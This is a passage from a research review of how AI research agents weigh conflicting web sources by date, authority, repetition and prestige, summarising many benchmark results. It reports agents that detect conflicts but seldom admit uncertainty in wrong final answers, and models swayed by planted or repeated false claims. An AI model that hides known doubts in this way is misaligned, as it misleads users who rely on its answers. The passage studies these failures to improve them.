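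The newest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, did much better. Its confidence fell by about 10 points and its accuracy by 11 to 13, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

Models that state their confidence in words have shown the same weakness. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a correct passage, then added two passages that contradicted it. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about a third. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident. The researchers reduced the gap by training models on about 2,000 examples, partly by teaching them to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict. That fallback is risky for a research agent, because a model's own knowledge can't include a resignation that happened after its training.

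### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Larger agents can notice a conflict and still not mention it. Sun and colleagues ran several agents on long research tasks, choosing questions that the underlying model had answered confidently but wrongly before searching. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at recognising conflicts as it worked, but on one set of tasks it acknowledged any uncertainty in only 13.9% of its wrong final answers. An agent running GPT-5 did so in 1.6%.

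A short added instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts raised these figures to about 61% for both, but GPT-5's accuracy on the same tasks fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that doubted everything would score 100%, and the improvement may include a lot of needless hedging. Sun and colleagues suggest that models learned not to express doubt from tests that reward lucky guesses but give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

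An agent can also sound cautious and still leave out the other side. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to public search and research tools in August 2025. The deep research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of them, but fewer than 20% of answers were both one-sided and highly confident. Microsoft's Copilot was the most one-sided, but none of its one-sided answers got the top confidence rating. Many of the questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, were leading, which makes a one-sided answer more likely. But a user who has heard a rumour may ask a leading question too.

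### Declining to answer

If the evidence is poor enough, the agent can decline to choose, but models seldom do. In *Whose Facts Win?*, most models usually picked an answer even when "can't be answered" was an option.

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) tested this with invented people whose plans, diaries and device records disagreed about things like how much they exercised. GPT-5.4 declined about 5–8% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 declined none. Declining raised the models' accuracy on the remaining questions by less than two percentage points, so the models weren't good at picking out the questions they would get wrong.

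A simpler statistical program did better. It learned from labelled examples how each kind of record tends to be wrong, and it declined to answer when its best answer was not far enough ahead of its second best. When it had to answer every question, it was right 80.3% of the time. When it could decline, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. A research agent has no such training data for a forum it has never seen, but a search company could collect some.

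Han and colleagues also found that confidence alone is a poor guide to when a model should decline. When the models saw only the wrong page, the quarter of answers they were most confident in was slightly less accurate than their answers overall. Han and colleagues then subtracted a second model's estimate of the risk of a confident error from each answer's confidence. The top quarter by this new score was 33 points more accurate than the top quarter by confidence alone. But they trained the second model separately for each arrangement of pages, and a real agent wouldn't know that it had seen only the wrong page.

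Giving both claims usually helps the user more than refusing to answer. Someone who reads "I can't determine who runs the company" doesn't learn that there is a name to check or a rumour to ask about.

### Too many caveats, and rumours that look like views

Critics reply that if an agent reports every disagreement, the caveats will make its answers hard to find. GPT-5's deep research answers in the *DeepTRACE* test were already long, averaging 142 statements. False alarms are also common. In a test by Khatri and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported a conflict on a quarter of the 96 questions where the experts had found none. Readers who see a warning on every answer will probably stop reading warnings, including the one about the chief executive.

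Disclosure can also make a baseless rumour look like one side of a debate. A long search is likely to turn up at least one false report, as calculated earlier, so an agent that mentioned every such report would often pass on something false. *ConflictScore* would encourage this, because it gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical authority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tried having a model first rate how trustworthy the sources were, but this raised accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

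Defenders answer that an agent should decide whether to mention a claim based on how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake. The threshold for changing an answer balances the harm of a false update against the harm of a stale answer. The threshold for mentioning a claim replaces the harm of a false update with that of a needless mention, which is usually small. If missing a real resignation is 20 times as bad as reading one unnecessary sentence, the agent should mention the post whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. With a month-old company page, the chance was 6%, just high enough for the agent to mention the post. If the post links to a satirical article, the chance drops back to 1% and the agent can leave it out.

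An agent should have much stronger evidence before it repeats a claim that could hurt someone. If a post says that someone resigned because she stole money, for example, repeating it could harm an innocent person.

In the drug case, if the blogger cites no study, the agent can describe how certain the reviewers were without mentioning the blog. If the user asks about the blog post, the agent should explain why it doesn't change the answer.

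This reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on the agent being able to estimate the probabilities, and the experiments on confidence suggest that many models do this badly. A poorly calibrated agent will leave out some true reports and include some baseless ones. It should still do less harm than an agent that hides every conflict or reports every one, because a rough estimate is enough in the clearest cases.

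### A bad answer and a good one

Call the company Norvale and its chief executive Anna Reyes. The page that names her is two years old, the forum post is from yesterday, and the agent has found nothing else. Here is a bad answer to the question of who runs Norvale:

> Some sources say Anna Reyes is Norvale's chief executive, while others say she has stepped down. Leadership can change quickly, so it's worth checking an official source.

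This admits the conflict but gives the user almost nothing to work with. It turns one anonymous post into "others", leaves out the dates and doesn't say which claim is likelier. It also sends the user to an official source, when the official page is the one that may be out of date. A better answer would be:

> Anna Reyes may no longer run Norvale. The company's website names her as chief executive, but the page dates from December 2024. On 4 December 2026 an anonymous forum user wrote that she had resigned. I found no announcement or news report confirming this. I roughly estimate a 60% chance that she has left. Norvale's press office should be able to tell you.

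The estimate comes from the earlier calculation, which gave 62%, and the answer rounds it because the inputs were guesses. If the page were only a month old, the post would probably be wrong, so the agent should begin with the official name and add the rumour in one sentence:

> Anna Reyes runs Norvale, according to a page the company published last month. An anonymous forum post from yesterday says she has resigned, but I found nothing to confirm it and think it is probably wrong.

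## Whether models give dates and sources the right weight

To write the better answer about Norvale, a model has to notice that the company's page is two years old and that the forum user is anonymous, and take both facts into account in its estimate. All six positions assume that models can do this. A rule to trust the more authoritative source doesn't help if the agent can identify that source but then ignores it.

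Researchers usually test this by giving a model two pages that disagree, swapping only the pages' dates or publishers, and checking whether the answer changes. If the model's answer matches a page 80% of the time when that page has the newer date and 30% of the time when it has the older one, the effect of the date is 50 percentage points.

### Early tests with dates and publishers

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested eight models, all of them old by now, on 125 yes-or-no questions. The questions were about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit leopards' genes, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4 wrote one page supporting yes and one supporting no for each question. Chiang and Lee dated one page April 2020 and the other April 2024, then swapped the dates.

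When the prompt included today's date, GPT-4 Turbo answered "no" to 93% of the questions if the page supporting "no" was the newer one, and to 20% if it was the older one. Without today's date, the figures were 76% and 42%. Claude 3 Haiku hardly responded to the pages' dates unless the prompt included today's date. When the prompt included today's date and the models explained their reasoning, swapping the pages' dates significantly changed the answers of all eight models.

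Swapping the publishers did much less. GPT-4 Turbo answered no to 80% of the questions when the page supporting no came from Wikipedia, and to 78% when it came from the blogging site WordPress. When the models explained their reasoning, the swap had no significant effect on any of them. Most of them mentioned the publishers in their answers, and when Chiang and Lee asked directly which site was more trustworthy, the models knew it was Wikipedia. (Newer models do show preferences among types of source.)

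The leopard question shows why a newer page isn't always more reliable. A project that had failed by 2020 may have succeeded by 2024, so a newer yes could be an update. But if the 2020 page reports a success and the 2024 page denies it, one of them must be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo accepted a newer no at least as readily as a newer yes, so it probably followed the date without considering whether the fact could have changed.

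In August 2026, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues reported a similar pattern in seven small open-weight models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. Each model had to predict whether a risk score would be high or low a minute later, based on a list of readings and a written summary that pointed in opposite directions. In one version, the readings and the summary covered different periods, and the later one was right. In another, they covered the same period, but either half the readings were missing or a note said that the summary came from partly corrupted data. The undamaged source was always right.

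Most of the models lost more accuracy when they had to use the damage as a clue than when they had to use the time, so they followed recency more consistently than stated reliability. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because when half the readings are missing and the rest show a low risk, a sensible person might still believe the remaining readings over a summary that calls the risk high.

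The models did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted the evidence it had supposedly analysed. If the forecast came last in the prompt, some of the Qwen3 and Gemma models followed it almost every time, although it was always wrong. The agents in *DRNOISE* were similarly prone to trust a document that simply stated an answer.

### Recognising the better source without using it

A model might ignore a source's reliability because it can't identify which source is more reliable, or because it can but doesn't use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these explanations in *What Counts as Evidence?* by testing 13 models on 500 invented scenarios.

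In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about which of two cabinets holds a binder. The prompt includes eight earlier reports by each observer and what later checks found. One observer was right seven times and the other four. The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, in a separate request, which cabinet the evidence supports. They then swap the two track records, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again.

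These are results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns give the size of each effect in percentage points:

| Model | Recognised the better record | Track records | Event time | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 25 | 2 |
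| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 | 52 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 44 | 8 |

All eight models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice of cabinet every time the observers' records were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. Mistakes in identifying the better observer can't explain this difference. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both times, the effect of swapping the records was still under one point.

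We can roughly calculate how much swapping the observers' track records should matter. With two possible answers, an observer who is right four times out of eight is no better than a coin toss. An observer who is right seven times out of eight has a likelihood ratio of 7. If both cabinets were equally likely to begin with, the better observer is right 87.5% of the time, so a model that always picks the likelier answer should change its answer whenever the track records are swapped. Eight reports are a small sample, and each scenario also includes a trusted record from earlier in the day, which could justify switching less often. But a model would need to be very confident that binders stay where they are to justify never switching.

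GPT-5.4 made little use of track records, but its choices did depend on where reports came from. In another test, two reports either came from separate original records or repeated the same one, and this difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. An agent built on GPT-5.4 might therefore be good at discounting forum threads that copy each other but still give too much weight to a forum that is often wrong.

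### Separate tests, not a contest

The event-time figures come from a different set of scenarios. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00. Reports arriving at 13:00 place it somewhere else at either 08:00 or 12:00. The model has to say where the binder is at 14:00. A report about 12:00 could be an update, but one about 08:00 is already out of date. The effect is how much more often the model chooses the reported location when the report describes 12:00 than when it describes 08:00.

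GPT-5.4 scored 68 on the event-time test and 6 on the track-record test, but these scores don't show whether it would favor a newer report over a more reliable one. The two observers in the track-record test describe the same moment, and the event-time test doesn't vary the observers' reliability, so neither test compares a newer report from a poor observer with an older one from a good observer. GPT-6 Sol scored 100 on both tests, which shows that it uses each cue when the two don't conflict.

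The size of each effect also depends on how much the researchers changed the cue. If one observer had been right eight times and the other never, the track-record effects might have been much larger. Moving a report from 08:00 to 12:00 is a large change, because it determines whether the report can be an update.

Another part of the benchmark comes closer to a contest between newer and more authoritative sources. It again has a trusted record about 10:00 and newer reports about 12:00, but now the observers behind the reports have either all been right seven times out of eight or all been right four times out of eight. This difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, Grok 4.3's by 49, Claude Opus 4.7's by 24, GPT-5.4's by 11 and Qwen3.8-27B's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol apparently let newer reports replace the trusted record when the observers were good, and hardly ever when they were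 right only half the time. A defender of authority would want an agent to treat the forum post about the chief executive in the same way.

These scenarios have a right answer only when a later check settles the question. In those cases, the models in the table were right 97–100% of the time. The other scenarios show what influences a model's choices, but not how often it would give outdated answers or make false updates.

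### What a written rule changed

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the track records, by adding text to the prompt just before the question. The figures are the effect of swapping the track records, in percentage points:

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
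| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, the model had to consider each source's track record, the quality of its evidence, whether the reports were independent, and when the events happened. It was not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as confirmation, or to let the order of the text alone decide the answer. The rule didn't specify which consideration should take priority, but it still had a much larger effect on the two bigger models than organising the facts did.

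Track records still had no effect on the smallest model's choices, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. With the rule and the organised facts, the order of the text changed the two larger models' choices by less than 2 points, down from 42 and 27. Not much of this drop can be attributed to the rule, because the irrelevant text alone more than halved the effect.

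An agent's developer could copy this approach by having the agent list, for each claim, who made it, how they knew, when the event happened and which other pages repeat it. The agent would then read a weighting rule before answering. This might not work for every model, since repeating the exact track records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B in a separate test. The researchers also never tried the rule without the list of facts, and they supplied those facts themselves. An agent would seldom have eight checked reports for a real forum user, so it would often have to leave the most useful entry blank.

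### Dates that carry no information

A model may respond to dates even when they are irrelevant to the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 searches, then added an invented publication date to each passage and had the models rank them again. They dated the last-ranked passage 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on up to the first-ranked passage, which they dated 1926.

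The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of searches. Llama 3 8B had the largest shift. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models usually moved less than smaller ones from the same developer. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

If the dates alone had determined the ranking, the list would have reversed and the top ten would have become 90 years newer. The largest average shift was only about 5% of that. The design also biases the result toward newer dates, because the top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates and any passage that replaced one of them had to be newer. If a model reshuffles a few passages whenever the prompt changes, the top ten will get newer even if the dates have no effect on the ranking. The researchers could have checked for this by giving every passage the same date or by reversing the dates.

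Fang and colleagues also showed four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They put a date of 1980 on the passage a model had preferred and 2025 on the other, and the models switched preference in 9–25% of pairs. This test has the same weakness, because every switch counts as a move towards the newer passage. Chiang and Lee's test avoids this by giving each page the newer date in one version and the older date in the other. Their results are better evidence that models follow dates, and Fang and colleagues' figures are best read as upper limits.

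### Old text with a new collection date

A page's collection date is when a tool fetched it, not when someone wrote it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (October 2026) tested whether models understand the difference. Oh, Jwa and colleagues gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its version date and a collection date.

In one example, a version from August 2024 says that the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 says he plays for the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025. In one condition, the newer version has a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July, and in the other, the researchers swapped the dates. The right answer is the Bruins in both conditions.

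The test covered 595 pages and five open-weight models. When the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question, the models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%, and Phi-4's from 51% to 4%. When a model no longer gave the right answer, it usually gave the outdated one.

Oh and colleagues tested several explanations on smaller sets of pages. The models still lost 38 to 51 points when told not to choose by collection date, so unclear instructions alone don't explain the failure. With invented records in place of Wikipedia pages, the losses were 92 to 96 points, so the models can't have been recalling old facts. But when both collection dates were months after the date in the question, swapping them lowered scores by less than 3 points on questions about the later date. The models seem to have favored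 a collection date on or near the date in the question, not simply the newest one.

Extra reasoning helped some models. Qwen3.5-35B lost 11 points with reasoning switched on, instead of 30. Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even though it also reasons before answering.

The swap had little effect on the two strongest models. On 128 Wikipedia pages, it lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by about 1 point and Claude Fable 5.1's by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and these differences could all be due to chance. Memory doesn't explain their success, because without the pages GPT-6 Astra answered at most 22% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 at most 8%. On the invented records, both models scored 100% when set to reason at length. At a lower setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't exactly match the expected one, but nearly all its answers still included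 the right name.

For a weaker model, the simplest precaution is to leave collection dates out of the prompt. Even when both versions had the same, genuine collection date, the five open-weight models scored 4 to 15 points lower than with no collection date, although the drop was statistically clear in only three. However, an agent needs the date a tool last fetched a page to treat the lack of change as evidence. The agent's software could store that date and use it in the calculation without showing it to the model beside the text.

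Software can also choose the right version before the model reads either, by taking the latest one dated on or before the date the question asks about. For questions about the earlier date, this raised the five models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points compared with showing them both versions without collection dates. This method works for successive versions of one page, but not for choosing between a forum post and a company's website.

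### How models can favour both old text and new dates

In *FRESCO*, rerankers often put outdated passages above the current one, which seems to contradict the evidence that models favour newer dates. Both can be true if dates affect rerankers only slightly but do so on every question.

A reranker could miss current facts and still favour newer dates where they don't matter. Suppose it scores passages on how well their wording fits the question, giving an outdated passage 0.82 and the current one 0.78, then adds 0.01 for a newer date. The outdated passage still comes first. But many other passages will score within 0.01 of each other, and the date will decide their order even for a question whose answer never changes.

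Models also often chose outdated versions of Wikipedia pages over current ones when the outdated versions had the more suitable-looking collection date. A model that follows dates closely can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't check what each date refers to.

A preference for new pages can also build up across stages. A search formula may give them a bonus, a reranker may favour them again, and the answering model may then give the most weight to the newest page it reads. An engineer who sets the bonus from search results alone could end up with an agent that accepts new claims far too easily. It would be safer to set it by checking the agent's final answers on questions about both stable and changing facts.

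### The model's memory as another old source

A model's training knowledge is like one more old source. It contains nothing from after the cutoff date, and the model usually can't tell when or where it learned a fact. It also may not be independent of the pages the model retrieves. If the model learned a chief executive's name from the company's website, the website and the model's memory are effectively one source, so their agreement adds no evidence.

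Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested when small open-weight models would follow a false claim in the prompt over a fact learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B followed false claims 90% of the time when the prompt presented them as definite, for example that grass was definitely purple, but only 14% of the time when the prompt called the same claims unverified rumours. Using "I am certain" in the prompt instead of "I might be wrong" made almost no difference.

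To find the cause inside the models, they also measured the average difference in internal activity between prompts that gave a claim high authority and prompts that gave it low authority. Then they took pairs of prompts that made the same claim with different authority and swapped only the part of the activity that matched this difference. This reproduced between 30% and 68% of authority's effect on the answers, depending on the model, while swapping random parts did almost nothing. These models therefore use stated authority to choose between a claim and their memory.

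The effect was easy to disrupt, however. On questions about states and countries, authority changed the models' choices by 45 to 49 points. After Shih and colleagues added a few redundant sentences that didn't change the task, the effect fell to between 7 and 12 points. A research agent's prompt contains far more irrelevant text than those few sentences.

Keeping the remembered answer was right in this experiment, because the new claims were false and the facts were stable. If someone had really resigned, the same reluctance to believe a rumour about it would produce an outdated answer. The experiment can't show whether models resist false claims more than true ones, because every claim that contradicted their memory was false.

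Models seem most likely to rely on memory over a newer page when they haven't read the page properly. The model that named PayPal's former chief executive hadn't opened any of its search results, and another model accepted outdated claims only when it had to find the right page itself. Once a page is in the prompt, models often follow it over their memory, even when their memory is right. GPT-5.5, for example, gave up most of its correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

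How a page is written also affects how readily models accept its claims. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) reports that some tests create a conflict just by replacing one name in a document with another. Others use a coherent account written to support the new claim, and models are highly receptive to these when they see no other account. Planted false stories are usually coherent, so tests that only replace names may overstate models' resistance to them.

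Some developers try to make models rely less on memory. One method compares a model's predictions with and without a retrieved page, and boosts the words that the page makes more likely. Huang points out that this also boosts a wrong date if the page contains one. Another system, ASTUTE RAG, labels each passage as coming from a search or from the model's memory. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

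An agent should give its memory more weight for a stable fact than for one that could easily have changed since training ended, but it shouldn't always prefer either its memory or a retrieved page. For both kinds of fact, it should open a source it can cite, because a user can't check a model's memory.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A test of whether an agent balances recency and authority well would have to vary both the authority of the newer source and whether its claim is true. The tests so far do only part of this. *HoH* treats every newer claim as correct, *DRNOISE* adds only false documents, and most of the scenarios about binders have no right answer.

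Researchers could start with 400 facts stated on trusted older pages, choosing them so that half the facts have since changed. For each fact, they would write a newer page reporting a change and present it once as an official announcement and once as an anonymous forum post, with the same wording and date. That makes 800 cases, with 200 in each combination of true or false and high or low authority. The false announcements should stay in a private copy of the web so that they don't mislead anyone.

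The agent would answer every question twice. The first time, it would see only the two pages. They don't show whether the change is real, so any difference between its answers for the announcement and for the forum post would show how much weight it gives to authority. The second time, it could also search the private web for filings, news reports and archived pages, which would show whether it can tell true updates from false ones.

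A single accuracy score would be misleading. Because half the claims in each group are false, an official announcement in this experiment is no more likely to be true than a forum post, and the score would penalise agents for a preference that is sensible on the real web. The researchers should instead report how often the agent accepts the new claim in each of the four groups. Here are invented results for three agents:

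| Agent | True, announcement | True, forum | False, announcement | False, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the newest page | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Follows authority | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Searches further | 95% | 70% | 20% | 5% |

All three agents would score equally on a test that used only true announcements, but the first agent would score highest on a test that used only true updates from both kinds of source.

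Researchers can combine these rates with an estimate of how often each kind of source is right. If 60 of 100 forum reports about resignations are true, the first agent would give 3 stale answers and make 38 false updates, the second 54 and 4, and the third 18 and 2. The same rates would work for a less reliable forum, because only the share of true reports would change.

With 200 cases in each group, a rate near 50% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers should balance the order of the pages and leave out collection dates. To measure the influence of memory, they should include facts that changed before the model's training ended and facts that changed after. They should also include both fast-changing and stable facts. A good agent would accept a forum post about a resignation more readily than one about a drug, even without further evidence.

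The second round matters most for deciding how to build agents. If searching lets an agent accept most true forum reports and reject most false ones, developers should focus on improving its searches. If it doesn't, they will have to decide how many false updates they will tolerate to avoid stale answers.

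## Whether models can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one

In the binder scenarios, each observer came with a track record, and nearly every model could tell which record was better. Web pages don't come with one, so an agent that finds a forum post and a company page has to judge them by their names, their contents and whatever the model learned about them in training. If it misjudges which is more reliable, giving more weight to authority will make its answers worse.

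### Rating news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high). A model could answer −1 if it knew nothing about a site. They compared the answers with a list that other researchers had compiled from six sets of human ratings, mostly by professional raters and fact-checkers.

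Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On the 3,606 sites that every model rated, the average correlation between two models was 0.81. The correlation between a model and the experts was much lower, from 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.58 for GPT-4o. (The paper gives the average as 0.59, but the eight figures it prints average 0.54.)

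The models' ratings probably agree so closely because the models were trained on much of the same text. Checking one model's rating against another's therefore adds little evidence.

Larger models declined to rate obscure sites more often than smaller ones, which tended to guess. Five of the eight models attributed aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose site is aldf.org. Research agents often encounter unfamiliar sites, and confidently rating the wrong organisation is worse than giving no rating.

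Yang and Menczer also looked for political bias, using 2,683 sites whose audiences lean left or right. Compared with the experts, seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4, rated left-leaning sites significantly more favourably than right-leaning ones. This result depends on the experts being neutral, since a lean in their ratings would also show up as bias in the models. Giving a model a Democratic or Republican identity in the prompt shifted its ratings towards sites on that side, while an Independent identity brought them closer to the experts' ratings than no identity did. An agent that adapts to its user's politics might therefore treat different newspapers as reliable for different users.

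All eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge sites better. The list also covers only news sites, so it can't show how well a model would judge a company's own page or an anonymous forum user.

### Which source a model follows

A model may rate one source higher and still give the other's answer. *Whose Facts Win?* tested how 13 open-weight models handled conflicting sources. The researchers gave each model two tables with different details about an invented person, building or event, such as two nationalities for the same woman. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

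The 13 models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Because the sources were invented, the models could judge them only by type. An agent can often do no more than that with an unfamiliar page, but type is a crude guide to reliability. For example, a government agency is a good source on the tax rate but may have no special knowledge of who runs a small company.

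The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated the opposite preference to the one it acted on. A developer who wants to know which pages an agent will believe should therefore test it on conflicting pages as well as asking it.

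### Repetition

Repetition was enough to overturn the models' preference for institutions. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the social media user. Their preferences moved by 30 percentage points on average, although the second copy added no new information. Attributing the two copies to different users moved preferences by 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, preferences moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government.

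The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. This is nearly the opposite of what they should do, since a copy adds no evidence.

Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The researchers then fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also prompted it to consider the sources. Repeating a table with no named source had moved the model 45.9 points away from the government's answer. Afterwards it moved the model 9.55 points, 79.2% less. The model also kept 72.5% of its ordinary preference for the government over an unnamed source. The test used multiple-choice questions about invented facts, so the method may work less well on real web pages.

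Even the way software divides up a page can change how much it influences a model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, September 2026) tested four small open models on 160 words from one document, shown either as one record or, in the same order, as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text made the models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Combining passages from four separate sources into one record made them 9 to 32 points less likely to choose the answer the passages supported. Some of this came from the extra headings and labels. With those held constant, the effects ranged from 0.6 to 13 points, all in the same direction as before.

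A long blog post that a search tool has cut into four passages might therefore outweigh a short official statement that arrives as one.

Liu and colleagues propose that software group records from the same origin before the model sees them, so that each origin counts once. However, they supplied the correct groups themselves, whereas an agent would have to work them out. In a small trial with invented products, tools that match text missed every group of reworded copies. A tool that compares meaning found the groups, but the researchers had written those texts from templates, which made the job easier.

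Grouping can also merge reports that are independent. Three newspapers that each phoned the company about the resignation will publish very similar stories, and software that treated them as one source would lose two confirmations.

### Telling the model about the publisher

If a model knows little about a publisher, software can supply the missing background. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search found a Mehr News Agency report that supported the claim and a BBC page that contradicted it. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, lists Mehr as untrustworthy. A model given this rating would have good reason to believe the BBC.

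Ge and colleagues collected 611 claims for which a language model labeled Google's results as conflicting. They asked three open models whether each claim was true, first with the retrieved passages alone and then with a description of each publisher beside its passage. Since 486 of the claims were false, a program that rejected every claim would be right 80% of the time. It would score only about 44 out of 100 on macro-F1, a fairer measure that weights the true and false claims equally.

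With background from MBFC, Llama 3.1's score rose from 66.1 to 68.0 and Mistral's from 70.8 to 73.1. MBFC doesn't cover every publisher, so the researchers also had a language model write descriptions of the missing ones from web searches. This raised the scores to 69.3 and 73.5, which are still modest gains. The paper mentions a 10-point improvement for Llama 3.1, but the printed scores rise by less than 5 points when the prompt is otherwise the same.

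Using the same information earlier in the process didn't help. When the software ranked passages partly by their publishers' credibility scores, Llama 3.1 fell to 62.8 and Mistral to 67.8, both lower than with no background. A credible publisher's page may contain little about the claim, and a single score leaves out most of what a description contains. Removing the least credible publishers before ranking made almost no difference. An agent should therefore read the relevant pages first and consider the publishers' reputations when it weighs the content of those pages.

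A publisher's reputation also identifies only some misleading sources. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) flagged 30% of the sources that misled on these claims as unreliable. Human annotators did worse, rating 70% of those flagged sources as trustworthy.

### False authority and prestige

Anyone can write that the World Health Organization (WHO) supports a claim. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested how such attributions affect four models, using 12 statements about health, four of them clearly false (for example, that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA). They first asked each model to rate its agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale. They then gave it a claim that contradicted its answer, attributed to an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor or the WHO. The supposed evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

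Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were nearly immune to clearly false claims. But their measure makes some large changes look small:

trust elasticity = points moved towards the new claim ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4. If a model moves two points, from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", after reading that the WHO has a large trial behind the claim, its score is 2 ÷ (4 × 4) = 0.125, which looks close to zero. The paper's appendix reports that attributing the false claims to the WHO shifted all four models by one to two points on average, although its results for individual claims show hardly any movement in Qwen3.5-9B.

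A model should take a real WHO statement seriously, but these models saw only a line in a prompt that mentioned the WHO. An agent is in the same position when it reads a blogger's claim that the WHO has found a drug useless. Mentioning the WHO doesn't make the blog post as authoritative as the WHO, so the agent should check the WHO's own website for the statement.

Prestige can also influence a model when it has little to do with the question. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose which of ten computer science papers best addressed a query. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count and author details. The researchers then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prestigious and obscure papers.

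The models changed their choice in 39.2% of cases, with rates of 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some choices might have changed anyway, because the models ran on their default settings, which usually allow some randomness. The drop in recommendations for prestigious papers is a clearer sign of bias. These papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap.

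Citation counts mattered less than one might expect. In a pilot with three small models, the researchers divided the influence of prestige among five signals:

| Signal | Share of the influence |
|---|---|
| Venue | 35% |
| Typical author's h-index (a measure of how often others cite an author's papers) | 29% |
| Highest author's h-index | 19% |
| The paper's citation count | 14% |
| Authors' institutions | 3% |

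This is fairly good news for new papers, which haven't had time to gather citations, but less so for new authors.

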